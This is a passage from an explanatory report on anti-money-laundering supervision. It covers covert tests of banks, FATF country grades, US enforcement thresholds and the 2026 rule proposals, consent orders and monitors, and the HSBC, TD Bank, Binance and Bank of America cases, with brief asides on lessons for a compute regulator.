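Banks were harder to test because lying to a bank in writing can be fraud. Findley, Nielson and Sharman therefore set up about a dozen real companies and sent truthful emails on their behalf. One of the researchers, who worked as a consultant, owned the companies. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021), an early draft of the study, describes the design. The researchers varied the apparent risk mainly through the place of incorporation: Australia or New Zealand for the harmless version, the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles for tax evasion, Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh for corruption, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. Some emails also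 stated that the owner would not disclose his identity. The researchers varied the stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks would relax their standards for a richer customer.

The researchers sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and got replies to 22.7% of the emails. They had earlier tried telephoning 95 banks that ignored a test email, and more than three-quarters of those couldn't be reached by phone either.

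Banks refused more often and made fewer offers when the inquiry came from the Pakistani company or demanded secrecy. Other warning signs somewhat lowered the reply rate but had little other effect, and turnover made no significant difference. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected many more and much larger effects.

The draft treated this as a failure of the rule that banks should match their scrutiny to the risk. The published conclusion is milder. The abstract to Findley and colleagues' replication data describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in their own summary in *Banking bad?* that banks fall back on routine and handle most applications the same way.

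The bank study is weaker evidence of missed laundering than the shell-company study. The companies in the bank study were real and their owner was honest, so a bank that opened an account would not have made a mistake. The emails also reached banks at the very start of the process, so a bank that asks every applicant for the owner's passport and investigates the risky ones later would look indifferent to risk. The study is useful for showing how banks respond to warning signs in a first email, but it does not measure how often they miss laundering.

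### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a tester submits *n* bad cases and the bank catches them all. If the bank's true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is roughly 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

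With 95% confidence, the miss rate is below 10% after 30 tests with no misses and below 1% after 300. After ten such tests, it could still be as high as 26%. A single miss raises the upper bound to about 15% for 30 tests and 1.6% for 300.

The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the shell-company rankings. In eight countries, no firm offered an anonymous company, but the ranking included any country that had received at least 25 emails. Zero offers from 25 emails is consistent with a true rate of up to 11%, which is worse than the international average of 8.4%. A country that received only 25 emails may therefore be at the top of the table by chance.

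These calculations assume that the cases are independent and of the kind the tester wants to learn about. Three hundred copies of one forged passport, sent to one branch, would be closer to a single test. Staff must also be unable to tell a test from a real customer. The tester needs harmless cases too, since a bank could catch every criminal by rejecting everyone. Some places did well in the shell-company rankings for roughly this reason. Utah, for example, had very high rates of refusal and non-response.

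Even a low miss rate may not stop a determined launderer. If every bank missed 1% of bad applicants, and rejected applicants could try elsewhere, someone who approached 100 banks would have a 63% chance of getting an account. This is a good reason to test what happens after a rejection, such as whether the bank files a SAR. A regulator could run hundreds of tests per firm only where there are few firms, as with large cloud providers, or where each test costs as little as sending an email.

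### How the FATF grades countries

FATF applies the distinction between a program and its results to whole countries. For technical compliance, assessors compare a country's laws and institutions with FATF's 40 Recommendations and rate the country on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how well the country achieves 11 outcomes and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. FATF and its regional partner bodies have carried out these evaluations since 2013.

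By the end of 2021, assessors had evaluated 120 countries, which scored much higher on their laws than on how well those laws worked. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% had only low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering, and 10% had effective supervision. Although 52% had adequate laws on company ownership, only 9% were getting substantial results from them.

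Part of the gap may exist because new laws take time to produce results. FATF gives this explanation for some of the low grades, but it also accuses many countries of adopting laws in a "tick box" spirit. Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that the measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate". For its fifth round, FATF planned to evaluate countries more often, focus more on each country's main risks, and follow up on specific actions. FinCEN (2026) similarly describes its April proposal as a shift toward effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance".

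The effectiveness grades are judgments that assessors from other countries form after reading reports, interviewing officials and businesses, and looking at statistics such as prosecutions and confiscations. The assessors do not send in people posing as launderers, so the grades are not outcome tests in the sense used here. Findley and colleagues pointed out in their original shell-company study that prosecutions and seizures give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed. A country might have many prosecutions because its police are good or because it has a lot of laundering.

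The grades can also be too coarse to be useful. If 97% of countries fall into the bottom two of four categories for prevention, the grade does little to distinguish a bad system from a mediocre one. A good grade on one outcome may also be weak evidence of performance on another. More than 80% of FATF members scored well on understanding their risks, compared with 19% of other countries, yet firms in rich countries were the most often willing to skip the ID check when they replied to the shell-company emails.

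Findley, Gullo and colleagues tested the link between law and behavior more directly, by scoring countries' laws on financial secrecy and laundering as of 2010 and comparing the scores with how often local firms had asked the fictitious consultants for identification. Firms in countries with stricter laws asked more often, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation (an *r*² of 0.17), so on these figures a country's laws are a poor guide to what its firms do. The United States was the most important outlier, with its firms asking much less often than its laws would suggest.

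### The case against testing results

Nobody knows how much laundering there is, which is a serious problem for attempts to show that crime has fallen and for measures such as the number of SARs. It matters less for seeded tests, because the tester creates the bad cases and can count them. However, a bank that misses 2% of test cases may miss a far larger share of real ones, because professional launderers probably work harder to avoid detection than testers do.

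People also game measures once something depends on them. Staff who expect fake customers can learn to recognize them, or refuse anybody who looks slightly odd. Testers can respond by changing their scripts and spacing out their approaches, as Findley and colleagues did with three-month gaps. Harmless cases help too, because they show whether a bank is improving its score by turning away honest customers. These precautions aren't foolproof, but banks can also prepare for a paperwork review, and they know in advance what examiners will ask for.

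The legal difficulties are greater for outsiders than for regulators. Findley and colleagues could invent customers for the shell-company study because they never signed anything, but they judged doing the same with banks too risky. A regulator's rules can permit the deception. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, states in its handbook that its representatives may pose as customers. In 2019 it published the results of visits to 122 car dealers and brokers, only a few of whom had told customers about the commissions they might earn on loans. A bank can also hire people to test its own branches.

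Entrapment is a further worry. In the United States it can be a defense if officials induced a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit, while British and Australian judges may exclude the evidence. Lord and Levi argue that covert tests only give a firm the opportunity to break the rules, and that their purpose is to improve compliance, not to prosecute. The first argument seems right for an ordinary application, but less so for an email that offers extra money to skip the checks. The second would not help a regulator that wanted to impose fines based on the tests. It would be safer to use a failed test as a reason to examine the firm's files.

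Employees may also suffer if a bank fires the clerk who failed the test instead of fixing the faulty procedure. Lord and Levi would publish only aggregated results, with names and dates removed. That protects the clerk but makes it harder for the bank to find out what went wrong. A regulator could tell the bank which procedure failed without saying who was on duty.

The hardest objection to answer is that testers can submit only the tricks they have thought of, and they usually approach as strangers. Lord and Levi point to research on the market for shell companies, which found that anyone can buy at the cheap end, while agents at the expensive end deal with people they know or who come recommended. A stranger's email never reaches that part of the market. Tests of banks similarly miss long-standing clients and the employees who help them. Testers could recruit trusted insiders, which Lord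 and Levi compare to asking them to wear a wire, or copy the methods in recent criminal cases, as Findley and his colleagues did when they impersonated people under sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But testers who copy past cases will always lag behind new methods, and a bank can pass every test while a senior manager approves an old friend's accounts without proper checks. An examiner who reads that friend's file is more likely to notice.

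## When a weakness becomes a violation

After an examiner finds a weakness in a customer's file or through a test, the agency has to decide how serious it is. The agency may respond to a minor weakness with a private comment and to a serious one with a public order. The money transmitter's bank, with its inadequate monitoring but sound currency reports, is somewhere in between.

### Grades of failure

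Isolated or technical violations are limited breaches in a program that otherwise works, such as one currency report that lists the wrong occupation for the customer. The banking agencies generally take no enforcement action over them, according to NCUA's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Joint Statement* (2020).

A deficiency needing attention is a weakness that the agency wants corrected, even if the bank has not broken a specific rule. The agency usually communicates it through a matter requiring attention.

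A program violation is a breach of the rule that requires an adequate AML program. The agency can cite one only if it concludes that the program as a whole falls short of the legal standard, or that one pillar is weak enough to make the whole program fall short.

A systemic failure affects a whole process or line of business. If a software fault stops a bank from reporting any large cash deposits for six months, the failure is systemic even if the rest of the program is sound. A systemic failure can also be a program violation, because "systemic" describes how far the failure spreads and "program violation" identifies the rule that the bank broke. Under the FFIEC manual, agencies should consider enforcement when violations are systemic or repeated, as Davis Polk's *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026) points out.

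### The order that regulators must issue

An agency can usually choose whether to act on a violation, but by law it must act when a bank's AML program fails. In 1986 Congress told the banking agencies to make every bank "establish and maintain" reasonable procedures for complying with the BSA and for checking that it does. The agencies issued their rules in January 1987, five years before Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA explain that banks now have this duty under two separate laws, one administered by FinCEN and the other by the banking agencies.

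Section 8(s) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 USC 1818(s)) requires a banking agency to issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank has failed to establish and maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, or has failed to correct a problem with the program that the agency had already reported to it. The order is a binding command to stop a violation and fix its causes. An equivalent law covers credit unions.

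In August 2020 the agencies' general counsels published a joint statement on how they apply this law, replacing one from 2007. The statement gives examples of when an agency "shall" issue an order, according to Orrick's *Agencies clarify BSA/AML enforcement* (2020). It also discusses how to treat a failure in a single pillar. For lesser program concerns, and for deficiencies in SAR filing or recordkeeping, an agency may take formal or informal action but does not have to, according to *Regulators clarify enforcement actions for BSA/AML violations* (2020) from ICBA, a community bankers' trade group. The Federal Reserve described the statement as a clarification that set no new standards.

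FinCEN published its own enforcement factors five days later. They include how serious and widespread the conduct was, whether the violator had a history of wrongdoing, and whether it cooperated, according to Money Laundering News' *Regulators Provide Greater Transparency into BSA/AML Enforcement Process* (2020).

The mandatory order makes it harder for a bank to talk its regulator out of acting. But the agency still decides whether a weakness makes the program inadequate, and an agency that prefers to have the problem fixed quietly has a reason to call the weakness a deficiency instead. The duty to act on uncorrected problems limits this somewhat, because a bank that ignores a reported problem can face an order even if the agency first treated it as modest. A compute regulator could adopt only this duty, since it is easier to show that a provider ignored a written warning than that its whole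 program is inadequate.

### The 2020 Act and the abandoned 2024 rule

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, requires the Treasury and the banking agencies to consider several factors when setting program standards and examining banks. One is that banks are spending private money partly for the public's benefit. Another is that programs should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones.

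The Act also requires the Treasury to publish national priorities, and examiners to check whether banks have incorporated them. FinCEN published eight priorities, including fraud, in June 2021. The law calls for an update at least every four years, but FinCEN was still using the 2021 list in April 2026.

FinCEN first proposed program rules under the Act in July 2024. The four banking agencies, including the Federal Reserve, followed with a joint proposal that August. The proposals would have required banks to base their programs on a formal risk assessment and boards to approve and oversee the programs, with six months to comply.

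FinCEN received 86 public comments, and a small number supported the attempt to modernize the rules. Many others called the proposal too prescriptive, and some expected the risk assessment to become another box-ticking exercise for banks that already assessed their risks. Credit unions objected that many of their board members are volunteers. No commenter supported the proposed wording that banks "take into account" higher- and lower-risk customers. Commenters wanted the Act's stronger language because they feared that examiners would otherwise penalize a bank for moving staff away from low-risk accounts.

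### What the 2026 proposals would change

In April 2026 FinCEN withdrew the 2024 proposal and issued a new one, with matching rules from the OCC, FDIC and NCUA. The new proposal uses the Act's wording on resources, makes risk assessment part of internal controls, lets senior managers approve the program, and allows 12 months to comply. Davis Polk considers banks' duties essentially the same as in the 2024 version. The larger changes concern what regulators can do when a bank fails in those duties, and they go beyond what the Act required.

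FinCEN would separate establishing a program from maintaining it. To establish a program, a bank would have to design all four pillars, with a compliance officer located in the United States, and update the design when its risks change. To maintain the program, the bank would have to implement it "in all material respects". A program that met both requirements would count as effective, regardless of how much laundering the bank caught.

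Regulators could act on any failure to establish a program. But once a bank has properly established one, they could take major action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to implement it. Major action includes FinCEN's enforcement actions and "significant supervisory actions", which are written findings in which regulators tell a bank to make significant or program-wide repairs. Many matters requiring attention would probably count as significant supervisory actions, but informal comments from examiners would not. The new threshold would protect only banks, not casinos or other businesses with AML programs.

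Examiners would also have less room to disagree with a bank. FinCEN argues that banks know their customers and risks best, so examiners should not replace a bank's reasonable decisions with subjective judgment. If a bank moved five analysts from small cash deposits to trade finance, examiners could ask whether the move follows from a reasonable risk assessment and whether the bank knows about the resulting backlog. They could not object just because they would have divided the staff differently. FinCEN would hold the bank's independent testers to the same limit.

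An agency would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice, along with the relevant examination papers, before taking a significant supervisory action under authority delegated by FinCEN. The agency could shorten that period to deal with an unsafe practice. It would have to consider FinCEN's views but could still go ahead. In forming those views, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement highly useful information, which could count in the bank's favor.

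These proposed rules could not repeal section 8(s). The agencies can interpret "establish and maintain", but if a bank has not fixed a problem they already reported to it, the section requires them to order a correction, even if the problem is neither significant nor systemic. The proposals could still reduce the number of these orders, because an agency that formally reports fewer problems will find fewer of them uncorrected at the next examination.

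Under the September 2026 rule on supervision, banks need not respond to an examiner's observations, which are informal warnings. But FinCEN lists observations among the ways a bank may learn that its program isn't working, and warns that a bank risks major action if it fails to reasonably address such signs. A cautious bank would therefore have to act on some observations even though the rule doesn't require a response.

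### The Federal Reserve's version

On 7 July 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to propose its own rule, which would cover 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). These institutions include state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and many US offices of foreign banks.

The Federal Reserve's proposal makes the same distinction between establishing and maintaining a program and uses the same "significant or systemic" threshold, but it includes no duty to notify or consult FinCEN. The board gave no reason for leaving this out and asked for comments on whether to add it. Davis Polk notes that courts and politicians were then disputing how much control the president has over independent agencies, and that the omission could be read as a defense of the Federal Reserve's independence.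 WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) observes that the omission also departs from the Treasury's goal of uniform rules. Two banks with the same weakness could face different procedures because they have different supervisors.

Comments on the April proposals closed on 9 June, and comments on the Federal Reserve's closed in early September. As of early December 2026, none of the agencies appears to have issued a final rule. Because FinCEN proposed a 12-month delay, its new threshold is very unlikely to take effect before December 2027.

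### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose the caterer's bank files its suspicious activity report four days late because an analyst was ill. This would be an isolated violation, unlikely to bring enforcement either today or under the proposals. If a third of the bank's reports were late because it had too few analysts, regulators could take major action under either standard. FinCEN's examples of a failure to implement a program include procedures that staff don't perform on time because resources have become inadequate. The new threshold applies only to actions based on the program rule, so it would not excuse breaches of the separate reporting rule.

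In the second case, a bank starts offering instant payments but nobody connects them to its monitoring software. After a year, instant payments make up 4% of the bank's payments by value. Today the agency would consider how risky these payments are and whether the gap makes the whole program inadequate. If the program is inadequate, the agency must issue an order; otherwise, it can still require the bank to fix the gap.

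Under the proposals, the same missed transactions could lead to different outcomes depending on why the bank missed them. If the bank never assessed the risks of instant payments, its program's design is out of date. That could be a failure to establish a program, and the new threshold would not protect the bank. If the bank's policy called for monitoring but the technology department forgot to connect the system, the failure is one of implementation, and the agency would have to show that it was significant or systemic.

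FinCEN's examples don't fully settle which category applies. FinCEN treats a gap in risk assessment that leaves high risks uncovered as a failure to implement a program, but a bank that doesn't update its risk assessment may also have failed to establish one. FinCEN also mentions monitoring that misses "material volumes or types of transactions", but doesn't say whether 4% would be material. Banks would have good reason to describe such gaps as implementation mistakes.

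The third bank has an excellent manual that its staff ignore. It has not maintained its program, so section 8(s) already calls for an order. The proposals would also allow major action, and FinCEN warns banks against "paper programs" that satisfy the rule's wording without detecting or preventing crime. The result is harder to predict if staff ignore the manual at only three of the bank's 40 branches. The examiner would need evidence of how much business those branches do, how risky it is and how often staff skipped the checks. An examiner who read only summary reports might not have that evidence.

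### The arguments for and against

The Treasury's main argument is that examiners have punished the wrong things. In October 2025, Secretary Scott Bessent criticized a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". A bank that expects criticism for any missing form will keep analysts on low-risk files, so a higher threshold might free them for more serious cases. Comments on the earlier proposals partly support this. In 2020, commenters told FinCEN that unclear or inconsistent expectations from examiners made it hard to allocate resources, and in 2024 several asked it to confirm that an effective program need not be perfect. These comments are good evidence of what banks worry about, but they don't show that banks would detect more crime if regulators were more lenient.

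Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the July proposal. His *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026) objects to a "new, undefined standard" for enforcement actions and matters requiring attention, which he says might make it harder to establish whether banks comply. His complaint about the missing definition is fair, since both FinCEN and the Federal Reserve ask in their proposals whether banks need "significant or systemic" clarified.

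Davis Polk doubts the change would be so large. Existing guidance already separates systemic problems from isolated ones, most enforcement actions already involve systemic problems, and many of FinCEN's examples of material failures are familiar grounds for criticism. The three cases mostly support this view, since the new wording matters mainly for medium-sized failures. But those are the failures that supervisors would most like to correct before they grow, and regulators already have the power to punish the largest ones. *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Treasury announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America in October 2026.

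Davis Polk is also skeptical about the consultation. FinCEN had about 225 employees in January 2026 and no bank examiners, so its reviews could delay action. The Treasury Secretary generally may not intervene in matters before the head of the OCC, and it is unclear whether consultation would count as intervening. Banks may also regret the arrangement, because it would give FinCEN's enforcement staff a detailed record of the banks' weaknesses, which a stricter administration could use against them.

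*Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the latest international assessment, by the FATF and two other bodies, found the United States falling short in fighting money laundering. Critics can cite this finding as a reason not to raise the threshold for action, while the Treasury can reply that the country fell short under the current threshold.

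## Consent orders, penalties and monitors

The banking agencies can use several measures to make a bank fix its AML program, and FinCEN and the Justice Department have their own. HSBC, TD Bank and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance are among the best-documented cases.

### The ladder of measures

| Measure | Who imposes it | Public? | What it can compel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Banking agency | No | Repair of a named deficiency | Examiners confirm the repair |
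| Informal agreement | Banking agency, with the bank's board | No | Promised repairs, but no fine for breaking the promise | The agency releases the bank |
| Consent order | Banking agency | Yes | Detailed repairs, outside consultants, limits on business | The agency terminates it in writing |
| Money penalty | Banking agency or FinCEN | Yes | Payment | The bank pays |
| Growth limit | Banking agency, usually within an order | Yes | A freeze or cut in assets, branches or products | The agency lifts it or ends the order |
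| Deferred prosecution agreement | Justice Department | Yes | Payments, reforms and cooperation | Prosecutors drop the charges if the company has complied |
| Guilty plea | Justice Department and a court | Yes | The same, often with probation | Probation ends, but the conviction remains |
| Monitor | Justice Department or FinCEN, under a settlement | The appointment is; the reports usually aren't | Access to staff and records, and a response to recommendations | The term expires or the agency ends it early |

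Agencies don't have to escalate one step at a time, and they often combine measures. In October 2026, as *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) reported, the OCC issued American Express's bank both a cease-and-desist order, which governs what the bank must do next, and a $350 million penalty for what it had already done.

A formal agreement falls between an informal agreement and a consent order. It is public, and the agency can enforce it with fines. Orrick (2025) describes one that carried no penalty but required a bank to keep a qualified BSA officer, write new AML procedures and get the OCC's approval before appointing directors or senior executives.

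Headline penalties can mislead because agencies give credit for each other's fines. FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America in October 2026 includes the OCC's $750 million, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The word "willful" can also mislead. Bank of America admitted to willful violations, but FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) explains that in civil cases the government only has to show reckless disregard or willful blindness, not that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

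### One order, article by article

TD Bank's two US banks signed the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) in October 2024. It has 20 articles, and much of it follows the structure of an AML program.

Articles I and II state the OCC's authority and its findings, which the bank "neither admits nor denies". Article III gives the board 15 days to set up a compliance committee of at least three people, most of them outside directors, to oversee the corrective actions. Under Article IV, the bank has 120 days to submit an action plan that names the person responsible for each corrective action and sets a timeline. The board then sends the OCC quarterly progress reports.

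The bank can't carry out or materially change the plan until the examiner in charge states in writing that the OCC has "no supervisory objection". This phrase recurs throughout the order and gives the OCC a veto. In the article on appointing a BSA officer, the OCC adds that a lack of objection is not an endorsement. The board is responsible if the officer turns out to be a poor choice.

Article V requires an independent consultant to assess the whole AML program. The consultant must send its report to the examiner and the board at the same time, so management cannot soften the final version before the examiner sees it.

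The next three articles restrict the bank's business. Article VI caps its total assets at their level on 30 September 2024, using a two-quarter average. If the bank misses its deadline for complying with the order, the OCC can make it cut those assets by up to 7%, and by up to 7% more in each later year. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) put the cap at $434 billion, so the first cut could be about $30 billion. Article VII requires the board to certify, before the bank pays a dividend, that the repairs have enough money and staff. Article VIII bars new branches and riskier new products without the OCC's consent.

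Articles IX to XIV cover the BSA officer and staffing, training, internal controls, customer due diligence, suspicious activity and independent testing. They can require more than the general rules do. For example, the bank must document its reasons whenever it decides not to file a SAR, and it must send the examiner a copy of any notice to the board about a backlog in monitoring.

Article XV requires a lookback, in which a second consultant searches past transactions for suspicious activity that the bank never reported. Article XVI bars the bank from rehiring people involved in the misconduct, and the head of human resources must attest to this every quarter. Article XVII makes the board responsible for all the repairs. In Article XVIII the bank gives up its right to a hearing or an appeal, and Article XIX settles some technical effects on the bank's legal status.

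Under Article XX, the order ends only when the bank has made every repair, the repairs work, and the OCC has verified them after enough time to show that they last. The order doesn't define how much time is enough, and it sets no maximum share of suspicious activity that the bank may miss. The lookback comes closest to testing results, but it looks for past failures and won't show whether the new program works. A compute regulator could require a seeded test before ending such an order.

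### Monitors, examiners, auditors and consultants

Several kinds of outsiders may review the same bank's files at once, and their independence depends largely on who hires them and who receives their reports.

| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Who receives the reports | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | The agency | The agency, often from fees on banks | The agency and the bank's board | The agency, which almost never does |
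| Auditor | The bank | The bank | The board or its audit committee; examiners may read them | The bank, except for confidential material |
| Consultant under an order | The bank, if the agency doesn't object | The bank | The board and the agency | Normally nobody, since the report becomes part of the supervisory record |
| Monitor | The Justice Department or FinCEN selects or approves | The company | The government and the company | Normally nobody, unless the government or a court releases a report |

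An examiner returns every examination cycle, whereas a monitor serves a fixed term at one company and checks whether it is keeping the promises in its settlement. A monitor can't issue orders or fines, but has influence because the government can extend the settlement or revive a prosecution if the company ignores the monitor.

### HSBC and the report nobody could read

In December 2012 HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. It forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. The bank admitted that its US arm had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, and that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the US arm.

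Supervisors had known about HSBC's weaknesses for years. Its US bank signed a written agreement over its AML program in 2003, and the OCC ended it in 2006. OCC examiners then raised more than 80 AML matters requiring attention before the agency issued a public order in October 2010, a Senate investigation found in 2012. The agency had kept treating the problems as separate deficiencies.

Michael Cherkasky, a former prosecutor, became the monitor under the agreement. In 2015, prosecutors filed a summary in court that described progress as too slow. Judge John Gleeson had asked for the monitor's full report of about 1,000 pages, which he kept under seal. An HSBC mortgage customer then wrote to Gleeson asking to see it.

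In January 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version of the monitor's report. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, arguing that publication would show criminals where the bank was weak and make employees less willing to talk to the monitor. A federal appeals court ruled for them in July 2017, on the narrower ground that the report was not a judicial document because the judge had no continuing role in supervising the agreement. A journalist separately requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2024 another appeals court sent that case back to the lower court to examine more closely what harm disclosure would do.

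Prosecutors dropped the charges against HSBC when the agreement expired in December 2017. Three years later, reporters used leaked SARs, known as the FinCEN Files, to show that the bank had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, with the monitor already in place. One scheme can't show that the monitorship failed, and a bank that reports a scheme has at least noticed it. The monitor's full report would be better evidence of whether the monitorship worked.

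### TD Bank: 92% unmonitored

TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay $3.1 billion to four agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal. Its US bank was the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's monitoring software did not check domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most checks or several other kinds of transaction. The bank monitored only about 8% of its transaction volume and missed about $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One launderer sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a single day and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank failed to name him as the person making the deposits in more than 500 of the currency reports it filed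 on them.

Parts of TD's program "appeared adequate on paper", including a qualified BSA officer and written policies. Yet the gap in monitoring was so large that simply asking what share of transactions the software monitored could reveal it. An examiner could ask a compute provider the same question about its chip-hours.

Supervisors knew about much of this. In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined TD $37.5 million over a Florida Ponzi scheme, and the OCC told the bank to develop procedures for updating its monitoring as risks changed. In 2018 the OCC linked nearly all of TD's outstanding AML problems to delays in technology projects. TD still made no substantive update to its monitoring until at least 2022.

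TD had kept its compliance budget roughly flat. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) records that the BSA officer listed developing the program "within a flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment in self-assessments. TD nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024, when the investigations were already under way.

The settlements put TD on probation for five years and gave it two monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and one to FinCEN for four. FinCEN's monitor supervises a consultant's lookback and reviews the AML program, as JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN* explains. FinCEN also required, for the first time, an accountability review of what particular employees did or failed to do.

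Two years later, TD is still making repairs. It spent $561 million on them in its 2026 financial year and expects to spend $350–400 million in the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Management plans to finish its own part in 2027, but the OCC must then verify that the repairs last before it lifts the asset cap. The bank also plans to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028, which requires regulators' permission. In July 2026, two former mid-level employees were sentenced to prison, according to Ni's *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (2026).

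### Binance and the retreat from monitors

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to AML and sanctions violations and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. It also accepted two monitors, who began work in 2024. The Justice Department chose Frances McLeod of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance for a three-year term. FinCEN's monitor is Sharon Cohen Levin of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, who has a five-year term, according to a letter from Representatives Casten and Meeks.

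The Justice Department then changed its standards for imposing and overseeing monitors in the *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* by Galeotti (2025), who headed the Criminal Division at the time. According to Mondaq's summary, prosecutors should impose a monitor only when they can't expect a company to build an effective program or prevent repeat misconduct without outside supervision. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) highlights limits on costs and a requirement for regular meetings between the monitor, the company and prosecutors.

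The department also reviewed all its existing monitorships. By September 2025 it had ended those at the navy shipbuilder Austal USA and at units of the commodities trader Glencore and the bank NatWest, according to Blockhead (2025). Galeotti accepted that monitors can reduce repeat offenses, but objected that they "impose substantial expense and interfere with lawful business operations".

Monitorships had become rare before this policy. The department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025, according to figures published by Mondaq. But these figures exclude TD and Binance, whose cases other parts of the department handled.

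Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported that, by September 2025, Binance was negotiating to drop its Justice Department monitor. Accounts conflict about what happened next. CryptoRank described FinCEN's monitor as the only one still active, while Fortune (2026) listed both in April 2026 and asked whether the monitorship was on pause.

Unchained reported that internal compliance records suggested more than $1 billion had moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025. Binance disputes the reports, and its chief executive said the company had found no sanctions violations. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies about the monitors. In May 2026 the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship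 of Exchange* (2026).

The alleged transfers overlap with the monitors' first years, but outsiders can't tell whether the monitors missed them, reported them or lacked access to the evidence. The case also shows an advantage of two separate settlements, because the Justice Department couldn't release Binance from FinCEN's monitor. A compute regulator that relied on monitors would need to decide in advance who could end a monitorship early, and whether that official would have to publish the reasons.

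### Do orders work?

Several large banks have needed more than one enforcement action. HSBC's US bank was under a written agreement in 2003 and received another order in 2010. TD paid a second penalty 11 years after its first. UBS's US brokerage paid $14.5 million in 2018 and $125 million in August 2026, which Morrison Foerster calls FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the BSA.

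The Bank of America case is the clearest evidence that an order alone may not be enough. The OCC issued a cease-and-desist order in December 2024, partly because the bank had made too little progress on a customer due diligence problem that the OCC had already reported to it (OCC, 2024). More than a year later, the bank had completed few of the significant steps and was still failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to its investigators. The OCC responded with the largest penalty in its history. FinCEN has since required a lookback and an independent review of whether the bank's monitoring is effective, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026).

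These cases don't give a failure rate, because those made public are mostly the worst ones and enforcement agencies have recently concentrated on repeat offenders. A fair test would follow every bank that received an AML order and count how many relapsed. It would also compare them with similar banks that received no order, since a large bank with many customers has more chances to fail.

The size of the penalty may matter. TD's 2013 fine was small for a bank of its size, and its compliance spending stayed flat for years. The 2024 penalties exceeded the roughly $2.3 billion its US bank had earned the year before, and the bank loses business for as long as the asset cap lasts. Its compliance spending has since jumped, which is reasonable evidence that severe measures get a board's attention, although more spending doesn't always lead to more detection.

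Orders can also last for years. The OCC took almost four years to end a July 2022 order against Bank of America, according to Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order* (2026). The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018 over a sales scandal and kept the cap until 2025. The end of an order does not always mean that the bank has complied, because the OCC (2026) also terminates an action when the unmet articles are outdated or when it moves them into a new action.

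Economists have studied how banks behave after enforcement, mostly by looking at capital, lending and bad loans, which banks must disclose. Those figures can show whether a bank has become safer for its depositors. To learn whether the bank catches more launderers, researchers would need the monitoring data, lookback results and examination files from before and after the order, and the agencies keep those confidential.

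## Lookback reviews and the independence of paid consultants

TD Bank and Bank of America have to review old transactions, a process called a lookback. An agency orders a lookback because a repaired program catches only new transactions, while reports on the old ones may still help investigators. The bank usually hires a consulting firm to do the search, so the consultant works for the bank whose failures it is supposed to uncover. Between 2013 and 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) penalized three consultants for letting banks influence what they reported.

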